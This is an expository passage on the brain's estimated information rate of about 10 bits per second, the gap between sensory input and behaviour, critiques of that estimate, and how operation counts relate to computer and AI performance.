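The other option is to include evolution, which shaped the brain's wiring before the baby had any experience. Nobody can say how many operations that took, or whether to count only the activity of ancestors' brains or the whole process of living, breeding and dying.

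Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by estimating how much information evolution and experience could have put into a brain, instead of how many operations they took:

- Genome: 3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes
- Experience: 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years ≈ 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes
- Capacity of the synapses: 10^14 synapses × 5 bits = 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 60 terabytes

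By this estimate, the brain has room for over 10,000 times as much information as it ever receives, which may leave space for inefficient storage and a lot of duplication. The genome figure is a generous upper limit, since many of its letters have nothing to do with the brain. The figure for experience depends on the surprisingly low rate of 10 bits per second.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister calculate this rate from how many different things a person could have done in a given time. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

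The paper also covers people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 2^65, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. (The paper prints 10^16 instead of 10^19, but its 2^65 is correct.) In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the contestant inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
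|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

"Ten" is therefore a round figure for a range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The senses take in far more. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the roughly six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. The ratio of sensory input to behavioural output is about 100 million, which Zheng and Meister suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. Meister told The New York Times (2024) that the result was "a bit of a counterweight to the endless hyperbole" about the brain.

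In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow fingers are not what holds the typist back, because perception runs at about the same rate when no movement is involved, as with the cube. Zheng and Meister call the impression of seeing a whole detailed scene at a glance an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and the rest seems detailed because people can look there whenever they want.

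Unconscious processing is harder to dismiss. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including processes like walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information flow* (2025). Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw edges only within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, and adapting to this takes log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. But that example concerns what a brain learns over months, and their calculation doesn't cover the constant small corrections needed to keep your balance on a rough path.

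Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the rate measures changes in what someone is doing and leaves out most of the work of doing it. A person turning one face of a Rubik's cube has to place the fingers, hold the cube steady, coordinate muscles and correct the movement by touch, but the rate counts only the choice of which face to turn. Jiang adds that people might also have a faster stream of plans or meanings that never shows in behaviour, and that its size is an open question.

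The information rate of the same speech depends on whether we count its sounds or its words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words.

The ratio of 100 million is also partly due to measuring the eye and the typist differently. The figure for the eye is the most its cells can transmit about any pattern of light, while the figure for the typist includes only what matters for the text. Still, the brain clearly discards nearly everything the eyes send it, and even a hundredfold correction would leave a ratio of 1 million.

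At 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, the brain uses 10^12 to 10^14 events for each bit of behaviour, so a high operation count does not mean a high output. More neurons don't obviously mean faster thinking either. The prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, about as many as 5,000 fruit flies have, yet people mostly follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce much of how monkeys make simple decisions. Meister suggested to The Transmitter that the other neurons might be needed for switching quickly between tasks, as when a driver needs 10 bits from the mirror and then a different 10 from the speedometer, but nobody has tested this.

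But bits of behaviour are a poor measure of useful work too. A computer that spends a day testing whether a huge number is prime produces only one bit, yes or no, but the work is still useful. A person who thinks for an hour before making one good decision also produces very few bits. The estimate shows that a brain's enormous number of signals doesn't produce a high rate of action, but not how many of those signals were necessary.

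### When more operations do help

More operations per second do make a better computer when the program, the precision and the supply of data stay the same and the extra processors have work to do. Of two otherwise identical computers running merge sort, the one that makes twice as many comparisons per second finishes in half the time.

AI developers are often close to this situation, because they can use the same method to train a bigger network for longer. Carlsmith calls the availability of FLOP/s a key contributor to recent progress in AI. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as training computation grew, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase. Image classifiers improved in a similar way. A network that used about 100 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2 reached 80% on a difficult set of everyday photographs when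 any of its top five guesses could count, which was 25% better than the previous best. But developers usually improve their methods and data at the same time, so not all of the gain comes from computation. For example, two of Alibaba's language models with the same number of active parameters differ by about 11 points on a science test.

Operation counts can also rule out designs. A program that needs 10^18 FLOP/s can't keep up with real time on a machine that performs 10^15, however much memory the machine has. LineShine couldn't run the seven-layer network for every cortical neuron in real time, because that takes about 140 times its Linpack speed. But a program that needs no more operations per second than the machine performs can still be useless or run too slowly.

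*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) notes that estimates based on basic operations depend heavily on utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work. LineShine sustained only 24.44 petaflops when it simulated 86 billion neurons. At that speed, another brain model that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would take about four seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, even though LineShine's Linpack score is 22 times what the model would require.
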